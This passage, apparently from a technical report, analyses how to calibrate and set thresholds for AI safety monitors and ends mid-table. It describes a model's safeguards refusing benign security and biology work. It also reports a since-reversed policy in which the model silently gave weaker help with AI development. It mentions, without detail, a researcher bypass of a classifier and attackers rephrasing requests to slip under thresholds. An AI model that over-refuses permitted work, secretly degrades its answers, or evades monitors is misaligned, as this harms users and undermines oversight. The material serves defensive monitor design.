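This may have happened because the training examples contained written reasoning before each label. The reasoning usually reveals the label, so training rewards near-certainty once the reasoning is there. But this can't fully explain the result, because the hallucination detector also learned from written reasoning and improved in both modes. The safety result also comes from one model and one training set, so it shows what can happen but not how often it does.

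### Evidence from other tasks

A much broader study, *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026), covers translation, questions about a passage and school mathematics, but no guard models. It fine-tuned six models on each task and compared 12 ways of scoring confidence, which makes 216 combinations. Its measure of calibration tests only how well the confidence scores rank outputs by quality. The test discards the least confident outputs first and checks how much the quality of the rest improves. A perfect ranking gets 1 and a random one gets 0.

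By this measure, fine-tuning made the scores worse in 112 combinations (statistically significant in 43) and better in 104 (significant in 47). The paper concludes that the direction of the change can't be predicted from the model before fine-tuning.

The nearly even split is probably misleading, though. Some of the 12 scores measure uncertainty, so a higher value means less confidence, and the study doesn't seem to have reversed them. The orders produced by average token probability and average token entropy (how spread out the probabilities are) should improve or worsen together, but in all 18 combinations of model and task, one improved by about as much as the other worsened. With token probability alone, the order improved in 13 of the 18. It improved for all six models on questions about a passage and got worse for four of the six on mathematics.

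The size of the changes doesn't depend on this problem. The measure fell by as much as 0.290 from one epoch (a complete pass through the training data) to the next. The number of training examples made a significant difference in 31 of the 216 combinations. But only two of the declines between the first epoch and the last were statistically significant, so much of the change seems to come at the start. A developer who checks a threshold on one saved version of a monitor should still recheck it on a version saved an epoch later.

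The study also supports the explanation that training inflates confidence. From one epoch to the next, token probabilities rose for 51% to 68% of outputs, depending on the model and task. When Llama answered questions about a passage, 45% of outputs gained confidence without improving, and only 8% gained confidence and improved.

Research on instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of requests and good responses, more directly addresses whether scores match frequencies. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports that models are well calibrated on question answering before instruction tuning, even those with fewer than a billion parameters, and that later training can break their calibration. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, tested three models on multiple-choice questions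 in dozens of languages. The table shows results on GlobalMMLU, a set of questions in 42 languages, after tuning on the OpenHermes dataset. The last column shows results with label smoothing, which softens the training labels.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ECE before | ECE after | ECE after, with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 32.6% | 37.2% | 5.1% | 31.7% | 4.4% |
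| Mistral 7B | 35.4% | 37.2% | 4.1% | 5.3% | 4.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.1% | 43.9% | 2.3% | 7.1% | 3.2% |

The effect ranges from slight to severe, but instruction tuning doesn't always harm calibration. On a second benchmark, Mistral's error fell slightly after tuning, from 15.0% to 13.2%.

The result for languages missing from the tuning data matters most for monitors. In Yoruba, for example, the models became more confident but no more accurate. If guards behave the same way, fine-tuning one on English texts could shift its scores in Yoruba, and the developer might not notice because the tests would probably be in English too. An operator with users in several languages should therefore check the threshold in each of them.

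### Limiting drift during training

Label smoothing replaces the hard targets of 1 and 0 with softer ones. With two labels and a smoothing rate of 0.1, the correct label gets a target of 0.95 and the wrong one gets 0.05. The penalty is then lowest at a gap of log(0.95/0.05), or 2.94, and rises if the gap grows further, so training no longer rewards ever-greater confidence.

Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, tested label smoothing with three models and three sets of instruction data. Smoothing reduced the calibration error every time and barely affected accuracy. For Llama 3 8B on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, the error fell from 5.0% to 1.2% with one of the training sets. For Gemma 2 2B it fell from 34.1% to 2.0%. The benefit was much smaller for the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3. Huang, Lu and Zeng argue that a small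 model with a large vocabulary has trouble concentrating its probability on one token, so there is less overconfidence to remove.

The effect of smoothing on a guard's scores depends on which tokens share it. In this study, the whole vocabulary does. With 256,000 tokens, as in Gemma 2, each wrong token gets a target of only about 0.0000004, and the ideal gap between "unsafe" and "safe" is about 14.7, which hardly limits the score. Smoothing over the two labels alone would limit it much more directly. But it would also push every clear case towards the same gap of 2.94, which could blur the order among the highest scores. These experiments didn't measure detection at a strict threshold, so it is unclear whether smoothing would help or harm a monitor there.

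Label smoothing has also failed badly. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* describes a test in which models trained on one set of questions gave free-form answers to another. The average calibration error was 65% with label smoothing, compared with 8% for the models without extra training.

Another approach is to train more gently by adjusting the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the model. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) divide the learning rate by the square root of the current penalty, so a penalty of 4 gives half the learning rate that a penalty of 1 does. Training steps are therefore smaller while the material is still unfamiliar, when large steps are most likely to damage what the model has already learned.

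In one experiment, a small Qwen model was taught facts about invented authors and then tested for its confidence on other questions. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the Brier score by 14.7 points, while an adaptive learning rate raised it by 9.1, with almost the same accuracy on the new facts (83.3% against 83.5%). A low fixed learning rate wasn't a good substitute, because accuracy on the new facts reached only 65.8%. However, the Brier score here measures confidence that the model stated in words, not the probabilities of label tokens.

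Developers can also optimise calibration directly. CALM, the method in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, trains a model on labelled examples as usual, while also adjusting the scale and offset of the logits used in training. It adjusts them so that predictions on a separate set of inputs, which don't need labels, become less concentrated.

CALM was most useful when the test questions came from a different domain than the training data. There it cut Llama 3.1's calibration error from 17.8% to 10.5%, while temperature scaling raised it to 25.1%. When the training data matched the test, temperature scaling brought the error down to 2.2%, compared with 17.5% for CALM. CALM also reduced accuracy in the different-domain test, by about two points for Llama and about eight for Mistral.

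### Repairing the scores afterwards

Repairs made after training take less compute because they don't change the model's weights. Temperature scaling needs labelled cases, but several newer methods instead use the model as it was before instruction tuning. That version is usually better calibrated, so its confidence can serve as a guide.

This works well when the two versions give the same answer. When they disagree, the earlier version's confidence in its own answer gives little information about whether the other answer is right. Matching the two versions anyway can push the temperature far too high and make the tuned model underconfident. An earlier method therefore ignored disagreements. *SupportCal* (2026) instead gives each disagreement a weight, and reports a lower average error in nearly all its tests on medical and mathematical questions.

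*DiCal* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fits a separate temperature for disagreements. To estimate how often the tuned model is right in these cases, it multiplies the chance that one of the two answers is right by the chance that, if so, the right one is the tuned model's. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the target confidence is 0.48. On MMLU, the method cut the calibration error of Qwen3.5-9B from 13.8% to 0.7% without changing any answers.

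A guard would be a harder test for DiCal. With only two labels, one of two conflicting verdicts must be right, so the first number is always 1 and only the second affects the result. The earlier version of the model also has to be reasonably good at judging safety, which an ordinary language model may not be.

Using two temperatures can also change the order of cases. Suppose one request has log-odds of 2 and both versions call it unsafe, while another has log-odds of 3 and the versions disagree. If the temperature is 1 when the versions agree and 3 when they disagree, the log-odds become 2 and 1, so the second request now ranks below the first. An operator who adopts DiCal would therefore have to check the ROC curve again, which isn't necessary after scaling with a single temperature.

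The results on label smoothing, CALM, *SupportCal* and DiCal all come from question answering. They make it plausible that a developer could reduce drift in a guard, but they don't show how much detection the guard would keep at a false positive rate of 1%.

### Re-reading the threshold before a release

To recalculate a threshold after fine-tuning, the developer needs a set of attacks and a sample of benign cases that stays the same from release to release and never enters the training data.

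1. Score the benign sample with the new version, using the exact prompt that the live monitor will use, and store the log-odds.
2. Set the threshold so that it flags the allowed share of the sample, such as the top 100 of 10,000 cases.
3. List the cases that only the old version flags and those that only the new version flags, and have someone read both lists.
4. Run both versions on the attacks, each at its own threshold, and compare the detection rates.

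In the earlier example, this procedure would move the threshold from 0.9 to 0.993, and nobody would need to know that the log-odds had doubled and shifted. A large tie around the 100th case is a sign of saturation, and the threshold then has to go above the tied score.

Comparing the flags is useful because two versions with the same false positive rate can make different errors. Suppose both versions flag 100 benign cases but have only 70 in common. If most of the 30 new ones are questions from nurses, the update has shifted false positives toward nurses, although the overall rate is still 1%. Reading the flagged cases can also uncover attacks that were included in the benign sample by mistake. Even a few matter, because they take up places among the 100 highest scores and make the threshold too high.

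If the new version catches fewer attacks at its own threshold, the developer has to decide whether to adopt it anyway or keep the old one. The test attacks should include some that neither version saw in training, since a fine-tuned monitor can do well on familiar attacks by memorising them.

An operator with several thresholds, such as one for blocking and a lower one for human review, has to find a new value for each. In the example, a review threshold of 0.5 would move to 0.62 and the blocking threshold would move to 0.993, so adding the same amount to both would be wrong.

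A frozen sample reveals changes in the monitor but not in the traffic. If users start asking about a new drug or writing in a new format, the false positive rate can rise while the results on the frozen sample stay the same. So the operator also needs a recent sample from time to time.

### Updates by an outside provider

An operator who uses someone else's monitor may not control when it changes. One version of OpenAI's moderation guide says that the company plans to upgrade the underlying model continuously, and that custom policies based on the category scores "may need recalibration over time". The example code in OpenAI's *Moderation* guide requests a model called "omni-moderation-latest", which suggests that the model behind that name can change without any change to the operator's own software.

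OpenAI has tried to reduce the problem. When it released this model in September 2024, Kivlichan announced in *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* that its scores represented the probability of a violation more accurately and would be "significantly more consistent across future moderation models". That should make large jumps less likely, but users still need to check for them.

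The operator can score the frozen sample every day and compare the results with the stored scores. If the scores of identical texts change, the provider has probably updated the model, and the operator needs to recalculate the threshold. If the provider offers fixed versions, the operator can request one and recalculate the threshold before switching to a new version.

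## Where should the threshold sit when a missed attack costs more than a blocked benign request?

A monitor can block a harmless request or let an attack through, and the two mistakes rarely do equal harm. Blocking a student's question about viruses wastes a few minutes of the student's time, while letting someone get help with a biological weapon could lead to many deaths. The right threshold depends on how harmful each mistake is compared with the other and on how common attacks are.

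### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, C_FP the cost of flagging a benign request (a false positive) and C_FN the cost of missing an attack (a false negative). Flagging is a mistake only if the request is benign, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Letting the request through is a mistake only if it is harmful, so its expected cost is p × C_FN. Flagging is at least as cheap when:

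(1 − p) × C_FP ≤ p × C_FN

Solving for p gives the threshold:

flag when p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold on the probability of harm is 0.5. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.001. A request with a 0.2% chance of being harmful is then worth flagging.

The operator only needs to know the ratio of the cost of a missed attack to the cost of a blocked benign request. According to teaching slides from LMU Munich, multiplying all the costs by the same positive number leaves every decision unchanged.

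The two costs have to be comparable. C_FP is the extra cost of flagging a benign request rather than letting it through, and C_FN is the extra cost of letting an attack through rather than flagging it. If a flagged attacker still gets some help from a weaker model, C_FN covers only the additional harm that the stronger model makes possible. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, a 2001 paper, warns against economically incoherent cost tables. For example, an operator might charge 1,000 for a missed attack and also credit 1,000 for a caught one. This counts the same harm twice, so the operator will set the threshold about half as high as it should be.

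In *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026) applied the cost rule to alerts about computer networks. They assumed that a missed attack costs ten times as much as a false alarm, which gives a threshold of 1/11, or 0.0909. They applied this threshold to calibrated probabilities and compared it with a threshold of 0.7 on raw scores, which was meant to imitate analysts who act only when a tool seems confident. In their simulation, the cost rule reduced the total cost by orders of magnitude.

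The comparison changed the calibration and the threshold together, so it can't separate their effects, but the threshold probably accounts for most of the gain. Chowdhury and Tanvir also added a safety rule that escalates any alert with a probability between 0.45 and 0.55, even below the threshold. At a threshold of 0.0909 the rule has no effect, because those alerts are already above the threshold.

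### When fewer than 1% of flags are right

The probability in the cost rule is the chance of harm in live traffic, where attacks may be very rare. Suppose one request in 100,000 is an attack, and a monitor has a detection rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. Among ten million requests, 100 are attacks. The monitor catches 80 of them but also flags about 10,000 benign requests, so only 0.8% of the requests it flags are actual attacks.

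If a missed attack does as much harm as 1,000 false alarms, the monitor is well worth having, even though someone reviewing its flags would see 125 false alarms for every attack and might think it was broken. Without the monitor, the 100 attacks would do as much harm as 100,000 false alarms. With it, the 20 missed attacks and 10,000 false alarms together do as much harm as 30,000 false alarms. The monitor would do more harm than good only if a miss were less than 125 times as harmful as a false alarm.

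The threshold can be in the wrong place even when the flags as a whole are right often enough, because the cases just above it are less likely to be harmful than the average flagged case. Suppose a missed attack does as much harm as 1,000 false alarms, and a lower threshold would catch five more attacks but flag 10,000 more benign requests. It would prevent harm equal to 5,000 false alarms and cause 10,000, so the operator should leave the threshold where it is. Lowering it would be worthwhile only if the extra flags caught at least ten more attacks.

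False alarms add up even faster when a system looks for many things at once. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, describes a system that checks people against 1,000 suspicious attributes, such as visits to certain places, and flags anyone who matches at least 15. An innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching each attribute, and so matches five on average. Any 15 matches are enough, so although the chance of matching 15 particular attributes is practically zero, the system flags about 0.0226% of innocent people, or about 226 in a city of one million.

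Pollanen counts a system as unreliable once it is almost certain to flag at least one innocent person. By that standard, practically every monitor on a popular chatbot would fail. The cost rule is more lenient, since it accepts 226 false alarms if catching one attacker prevents more harm than those alarms cause. But a false alarm that leads to a police investigation does far more harm than one that leads to a weaker answer, so error rates that are tolerable for a chatbot could be too high for a city.

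### The likelihood ratio and the base-rate correction

Operators usually get a monitor's scores from tests with a far higher proportion of attacks than live traffic. To use those scores on live traffic, they need to separate the evidence in a score from the base rate, which is the proportion of requests that are attacks. The likelihood ratio measures that evidence by dividing the share of attacks that get a given score by the share of benign requests that get it. If 2% of attacks and 0.02% of benign requests score about 0.97, the likelihood ratio for that score is 100.

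By Bayes' rule, the odds of harm are the likelihood ratio multiplied by the odds before the monitor scored the request. With π as the base rate, the cost rule becomes:

flag when likelihood ratio ≥ (C_FP / C_FN) × (1 − π) / π

In the example with ten million requests, treating a miss as 1,000 times worse than a blocked benign request divides the required likelihood ratio by 1,000, but the rarity of attacks multiplies it by about 100,000. The ratio therefore has to be at least 100.

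Suppose the score is calibrated on a test set in which half the cases are harmful, like Hu's benchmark. The odds of harm before scoring are 1 to 1, so the odds after scoring equal the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 100 corresponds to a score of 100/101, so the right threshold on this scale is about 0.99, even though a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm.

The table shows the right threshold on the same scale for other costs and base rates.

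| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Half of traffic harmful | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.9999 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 100,000 | 0.00001 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.50 |

The usual default of 0.5 is right on this scale when the cost ratio happens to match the odds against an attack.

Instead of moving the threshold, the operator can correct the scores:

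corrected log-odds = log-odds of score − log-odds of test base rate + log-odds of live base rate

A test base rate of one half has log-odds of 0, and a live base rate of 1 in 100,000 has log-odds of −11.5. A score of 0.99 has log-odds of 4.6, and correcting for the live base rate lowers this to −6.9, a probability of 0.001. This is the same threshold the cost rule gives, so both methods flag the same requests.

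Forgetting the correction can be very expensive. Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense*, give a formula for the best threshold when the scores of attacks and benign requests follow two bell curves of the same width:

threshold = (μ0 + μ1) / 2 + σ² / (μ1 − μ0) × log(required likelihood ratio)

Here μ0 is the average score of benign requests, μ1 is the average score of attacks and σ is the standard deviation within each group. Scores can be any real number, as log-odds can. Suppose μ0 is 0, μ1 is 4 and σ is 1. A required ratio of 100 gives a threshold of 2 + 4.6/4, or 3.15. The monitor then detects 80% of attacks with a false positive rate of 0.08%.

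An operator who mistakenly used the test set's base rate would require a ratio of only 0.001 and set the threshold at 0.27. The monitor would catch practically every attack but flag 39% of benign requests, or 3.9 million out of ten million. At the assumed costs, that would be about 39 times as bad as having no monitor.

The correction works only if attacks and benign requests each get the same spread of scores in live traffic as they did in the test. Stucchio calls a change in the base rate alone a label shift, and derives how the calibration curve changes with it. Live traffic usually differs from the test in other ways too. For instance, benign test prompts are often written to look suspicious, while most real users ask about homework, recipes or code.

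The operator could also try to build the costs and base rate into the training data. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* proves how to change the share of benign examples so that an ordinary classifier makes the right decisions for unequal costs. It then argues that changing the mix has little effect on classifiers built with standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods. Language models may respond to it more strongly, but adjusting the threshold is still simpler than retraining each time the costs change.

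When attacks are rare, the right threshold is often near the top of the scale. Reasoning guards produce many tied scores there, so even a correctly calculated threshold won't help them much.

### When nobody knows the costs

The cost of a missed attack is often unknown. The operator can then set a limit on the false positive rate and choose the threshold that catches the most attacks within it. The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that the best rule of this kind also flags cases with a likelihood ratio above some cut-off. The cost rule and the Neyman–Pearson approach therefore rank requests in the same order but choose the cut-off differently.

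The next table applies three limits to the monitor with the bell curves, again with 100 attacks among ten million requests. The last column shows how many times worse than a false alarm a miss would have to be for the cost rule to choose the same threshold.

| Limit on false positives | Detection rate | False alarms | Attacks missed | Implied cost of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 61% | 1,000 | 39 | About 100 |
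| 0.1% | 82% | 10,000 | 18 | About 1,300 |
| 1% | 95% | 100,000 | 5 | About 27,000 |

An operator who sets a limit has therefore judged how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, perhaps without noticing. Many studies compare guards at a false positive rate of 1%. If a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, this monitor would be slightly worse than no monitor at that rate. Its mistakes would do as much harm as about 105,000 false alarms, compared with 100,000 if there were no monitor and every attack got through.

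A rough estimate of the costs is often enough to choose a threshold. Drummond and Holte (2005) note that researchers who study unequal costs have preferred to judge classifiers by their expected cost over a range of possible costs. Of the three limits in the table, 0.1% has the lowest expected cost whenever one miss is as bad as between about 430 and 6,700 false alarms. Two managers who put that number at 1,000 and 5,000 can therefore agree on the threshold.

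With the Neyman–Pearson approach, the operator can set the threshold using benign requests alone, without knowing the base rate. This is useful because nobody can count the attacks that a monitor misses. But a fixed limit on the false positive rate doesn't adjust when attacks become more common. If the base rate rose tenfold, the cost rule would lower the required likelihood ratio from 100 to 10. The monitor in the example would then catch 92% of attacks, with a false positive rate of 0.5%. If the limit stayed at 0.1%, it would still catch 82%.

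The limit also has to cover all of a product's monitors together. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated three security monitors, each with a false positive rate of 5%, and treated an alarm from any one of them as a detection. The detection rate rose from 62% with one monitor to 95% with three, but the combined false positive rate was 14.3%. These combined rates assume that the monitors make mistakes independently. Monitors that make mistakes on the same cases would add fewer false alarms but also catch fewer additional attacks.

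An operator who has rough cost estimates but doesn't trust the scores as probabilities can test several thresholds on labelled cases and pick the one with the lowest total cost. The slides from LMU Munich recommend doing this on data not used in training, because the theoretical threshold isn't always the best in practice. In their example, lending to a bad borrower costs three times as much as rejecting a good one. In theory, the lender should therefore approve borrowers who are at least 75% likely to repay, but for one popular type of model, the threshold with the lowest measured cost was quite different.

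Test sets contain too many attacks, so the operator has to weight the two error rates by the live base rate:

cost per request = π × (1 − detection rate) × C_FN + (1 − π) × false positive rate × C_FP

We can use this formula to choose between the earlier thresholds of 0.25 and 0.7 for the ten scored requests. The lower threshold caught one more of the four attacks and blocked two more of the six benign requests. If live traffic had the same mix, the lower threshold would be better whenever a miss was worse than two false alarms. If only one request in 100,000 were an attack, a miss would have to be worse than about 133,000 false alarms for the lower threshold to be better.

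### Harms that differ, and people who come back

Both approaches treat all attacks as equally bad, but helping with a pathogen is far worse than helping with an insult. *How to deal with the case when one class is rare?* (Elkan, 2001) summarises a paper in which Elkan and Zadrozny argue that costs and probabilities both differ from case to case, and that both may have to be estimated. Under the cost rule, a monitor with several categories of harm multiplies the probability of each category by its cost, adds the results, and flags the request if the total is at least the expected cost of a false alarm.

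Suppose that missing a request to write an insult is as bad as 10 false alarms, and missing a request for help building a biological weapon is as bad as a million. If a request has a 5% chance of being the first kind, letting it through has an expected harm of 0.5 false alarms, so the monitor should allow it. A 0.01% chance of the second kind gives an expected harm of 100 false alarms, so the monitor should block that request. A single score for the probability that a request is unsafe would rank the likely insult higher, so no threshold on that score could allow it and block the other request. The operator needs a separate score and threshold for each category.

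The harm from a false alarm also depends on how often it happens to the same person. Most people shrug off one blocked request, but someone who gets blocked every day may switch to another product. Average rates can hide this. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. An AI agent can make hundreds of tool calls in one session, as cozypet points out in *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, and each call can set off a safeguard. With a false positive rate of 0.1% per check, a harmless session with 300 checks has a 26% chance of at least one interruption, if the checks are independent. In practice, the false alarms will probably fall mostly on people who work in sensitive fields, such as nurses and security engineers.

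Attackers also retry after being blocked. If a monitor catches 80% of attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker has a 67% chance of getting through within five tries and an 89% chance within ten. Stopping one attempt is then worth much less than the cost rule assumes, unless the attacker gives up. Even at a detection rate of 99%, an attacker has about a 10% chance of getting through within ten tries.

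Counting flags per account helps against this. An attacker who tries ten times sets off about eight flags, while at a false positive rate of 0.1%, a harmless user has only a 1% chance of setting off any in ten requests. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic required that all the model's traffic be kept for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests, though it later exempted eligible business customers. But a virologist who keeps asking legitimate questions can collect as many flags as an attacker, so a high count doesn't prove bad intent.

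### The case of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's safeguards for Fable 5 illustrate these trade-offs. The company released the model on 9 June 2026 with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier flagged a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Anthropic's earlier models had blocked only a narrow set of requests related to biological weapons, but Fable 5 passed most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8.

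Anthropic gave two reasons for the broader coverage. It worried that well-resourced attackers would use the model for risky research, and the model had become much better at real scientific work. In one test, the model had to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. It did better than specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not explicitly trained it for the task. This ability is useful for gene therapy but could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

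The cost rule can justify blocking a whole topic. Suppose one biology question in ten million is part of a serious attack, and the weaker model's answer leaves an honest user worse off by ten cents. Blocking every biology question is then worthwhile if a missed attack would do more than $1 million of damage, which is far less than a pandemic would do. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones even to within a factor of ten. The fallback also matters, because an honest user loses less from a weaker model's answer than from a refusal.

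Anthropic also compared the broad block with delaying the release until it had a better classifier, which would have kept the model from everyone, including people with no interest in biology, for weeks or months. This comparison favours the broad block, though Anthropic itself chose to treat an early release as worth protecting.

Users complained almost at once. SC Media quotes Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive security research at IBM's X-Force, as saying that Fable rejected anything "tangentially cyber related", even a request to read a blog post. Matt Suiche, another security specialist, reported that asking for "secure code" triggered the safeguards. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) describes sessions that stopped in the middle of a task. We can't tell from these reports how common the problem was, but they are consistent with what Anthropic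 had said it expected.

Anthropic's classifiers block some requests that the company knows are probably benign, so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic calls this extra blocking a safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In a later post, it sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups. It prohibits work on ransomware and other malware, and blocks high-risk tasks that professionals do legitimately, such as penetration testing. It expects to allow many low-risk tasks, such as scanning public systems, but still blocks a large share of them as part of the margin. Ordinary debugging and secure coding should get through. This is close to assigning different weights to different harms, although Anthropic gives no figures for them.

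Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating how to exploit one. On 12 June the US government applied export controls, and Anthropic took the model offline for all users because it couldn't check their nationality. The model returned on 1 July. By Anthropic's account, the bypass did little harm, since every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests than before. The missed bypass had contributed to a shutdown of nearly three weeks, which a company will count as part of the cost of a miss. If the only cost were what the attacker gained, accepting more false positives to block this technique would look like a poor trade.

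### A new threshold or a better classifier

An update in August 2026 cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Since then, questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology mostly reach Fable 5. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, which was Opus 5 at the time of the update.

A higher threshold alone could have produced the same drop, but the monitor would have missed more attacks. For the monitor with the bell curves, raising the threshold to cut the false positive rate from 1% to 0.15% would lower the detection rate from 95% to 85%, which is a move along the ROC curve. If retraining also raised the average score of attacks from 4 to about 4.6, the monitor could make the same cut and still catch 95% of attacks, because the whole curve would have moved.

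Anthropic's rewritten rules spell out which harmless uses are exempt, and the company consulted internal and outside experts on them. Retraining a classifier on new rules can move the whole curve, and Anthropic says the classifier is now better at telling benign requests from dual-use ones, which have both helpful and harmful applications. The company also checked that the new version would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. However, it published no detection rates for the old and new versions, so outsiders can't tell how much of the 85% came from a better curve and how much, if any, came from accepting more misses.

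Changing the rules also changes which flags count as correct. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, from September 2026, announced about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cyber safeguards in Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Part of the reason is that users may now ask the model to find vulnerabilities, though not to write exploits for them. A flag on a request to find vulnerabilities could be correct under the old rules but would be a false alarm under the new ones. The number of interventions can therefore fall because the company has changed what it counts as harmful, even if the classifier is no better at recognising harm. ROC curves measured under different rules can't be compared directly.

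The change also shows how commercial costs affect the decision. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* quotes Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, as saying that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. Losing customers over false alarms costs Anthropic money, but that cost doesn't measure the harm to the person whose work was interrupted, or to people whom a missed attack would hurt.

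Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes programmes through which organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research can apply to use Mythos, the same model as Fable but with looser safeguards. The likelihood-ratio rule supports this. If vetting lowers the base rate of attacks from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in ten million, the required ratio rises from 100 to 10,000, assuming the harm from each type of error stays the same. False alarms also harm professional researchers more than casual users, which justifies an even higher threshold. The argument depends on the vetting, because an attacker who gets into the programme faces a much weaker monitor.

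### The dispute over hidden safeguards

A user who sees that a monitor has blocked a request can complain, but an attacker can use the same information to find a way around the monitor. Whether to tell users became a public dispute within hours of Fable 5's release. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the model's 319-page system card (a report on its abilities and safety tests) disclosed that Fable would, without telling users, give less effective help with cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

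Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "appalling" and anti-science. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said such "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolies. By the next day, Anthropic had apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to make these safeguards visible. It would send flagged requests to Opus 4.8, with a notice, as it did for biology and cybersecurity.

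In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic explains that it originally chose a hidden safeguard because attackers can probe a visible one, which therefore has to be robust, while a hidden one can have a narrower target and "very few false positives". *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by thezvi, quotes the rest of the statement, in which Anthropic warns that visible safeguards are easier to work around, so keeping them robust would mean more false positives until the classifiers improved.

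The warning makes sense because attackers can learn from a notice which wordings fail, then keep rewriting a request until its score falls just below the threshold. To catch the rewritten versions, the operator has to lower the threshold or train the classifier to flag a wider range of requests, and either change will probably catch more honest users. Anthropic gave no figures, so the size of the effect is unknown.

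Hidden safeguards may produce fewer false alarms, but each false alarm does more damage. A researcher who sees a notice can rephrase the question, appeal or use another model, but one who unknowingly gets a weakened answer may spend days looking for a mistake in the wrong place. The operator also loses the complaints that would reveal false alarms. The 0.03% figure is the share of traffic the safeguard would affect, and those requests could be mostly ones Anthropic meant to restrict or mostly mistakes. Out of ten million requests, 3,000 would be affected, and the people who sent them would have no way of knowing.

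## How can an overseer know that a threshold will perform as promised?

An operator might promise that a monitor flags at most 1% of benign requests and catches 80% of attacks. An overseer, who could be a regulator, a business customer or the company's own safety team, must decide whether to believe this. Often the only evidence is a summary number such as AUROC or F1, which doesn't give either rate at the operator's threshold. Even a direct test of the threshold may use too few cases, or cases unlike those in deployment.

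### A high AUROC with a weak alarm

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested monitors that use a probe, a small classifier that turns a model's internal activations (the numbers the model computes as it processes text) into a score. The statistical lessons apply equally to scores read from label tokens, because they don't depend on how a monitor produces its scores.

One of these monitors, which also used the words of the text, looked for high-stakes requests and had an AUROC of 0.957. At a threshold meant to keep the false positive rate within 5%, it detected only 64% of those requests. The threshold was stricter than intended and flagged just 0.7% of benign requests. Gao had only 69 benign cases for setting it, so to be 95% sure of staying within 5%, Gao had to place it at the highest of the 69 scores. The small sample therefore explains some of the missed requests.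 At a threshold meant to keep the rate within 10%, the monitor detected 74% of high-stakes requests and flagged 2.3% of benign ones.

Thresholds can also turn out too loose. In a test of monitors that predict whether a chatbot will refuse a request, a threshold set for 10% false positives, with no allowance for chance, produced 11.4%. In a third test, a monitor had an AUROC of 0.92 for single attempts by an AI agent, but at its 5% setting it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent acted unsafely.

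### What a ranking by F1 leaves out

F1 doesn't show the operating point either. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* compares guard models on 7,232 prompts from three public test sets, and its headline ranking uses average F1. NVIDIA, which makes several of the guards, partnered on the project, though Artificial Analysis says it did the analysis independently.

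On a test set that is half harmful, a guard that catches 95% of attacks and flags 25% of benign requests has an F1 of 0.86, the same as a guard that catches 78% of attacks and flags under 3% of benign requests. The two guards suit different products, but the F1 ranking would tie them. Artificial Analysis recognises this and also publishes a chart of the two kinds of error.

F1 also depends on the share of harmful cases, which is about 7% in ToxicChat and 44% in XSTest. A guard with a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% on both would have an F1 of 0.70 on ToxicChat and 0.92 on XSTest.

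The ranking uses each guard's written verdicts, so a guard can rank low merely because of its default threshold. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), which tests guards in Southeast Asian languages, varied the threshold and found that ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 3 had their highest F1 at a threshold of around 0.1. *TRACE* (2026), another benchmark, still calls F1 "a reliable indicator of safety judgment correctness", but it also reports both error rates.

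Choosing a threshold by F1 can do more damage than ranking guards by it. *Gate AI* (2026), a vendor's evaluation of its own monitor, gives results at two thresholds:

| Threshold | Detection rate | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
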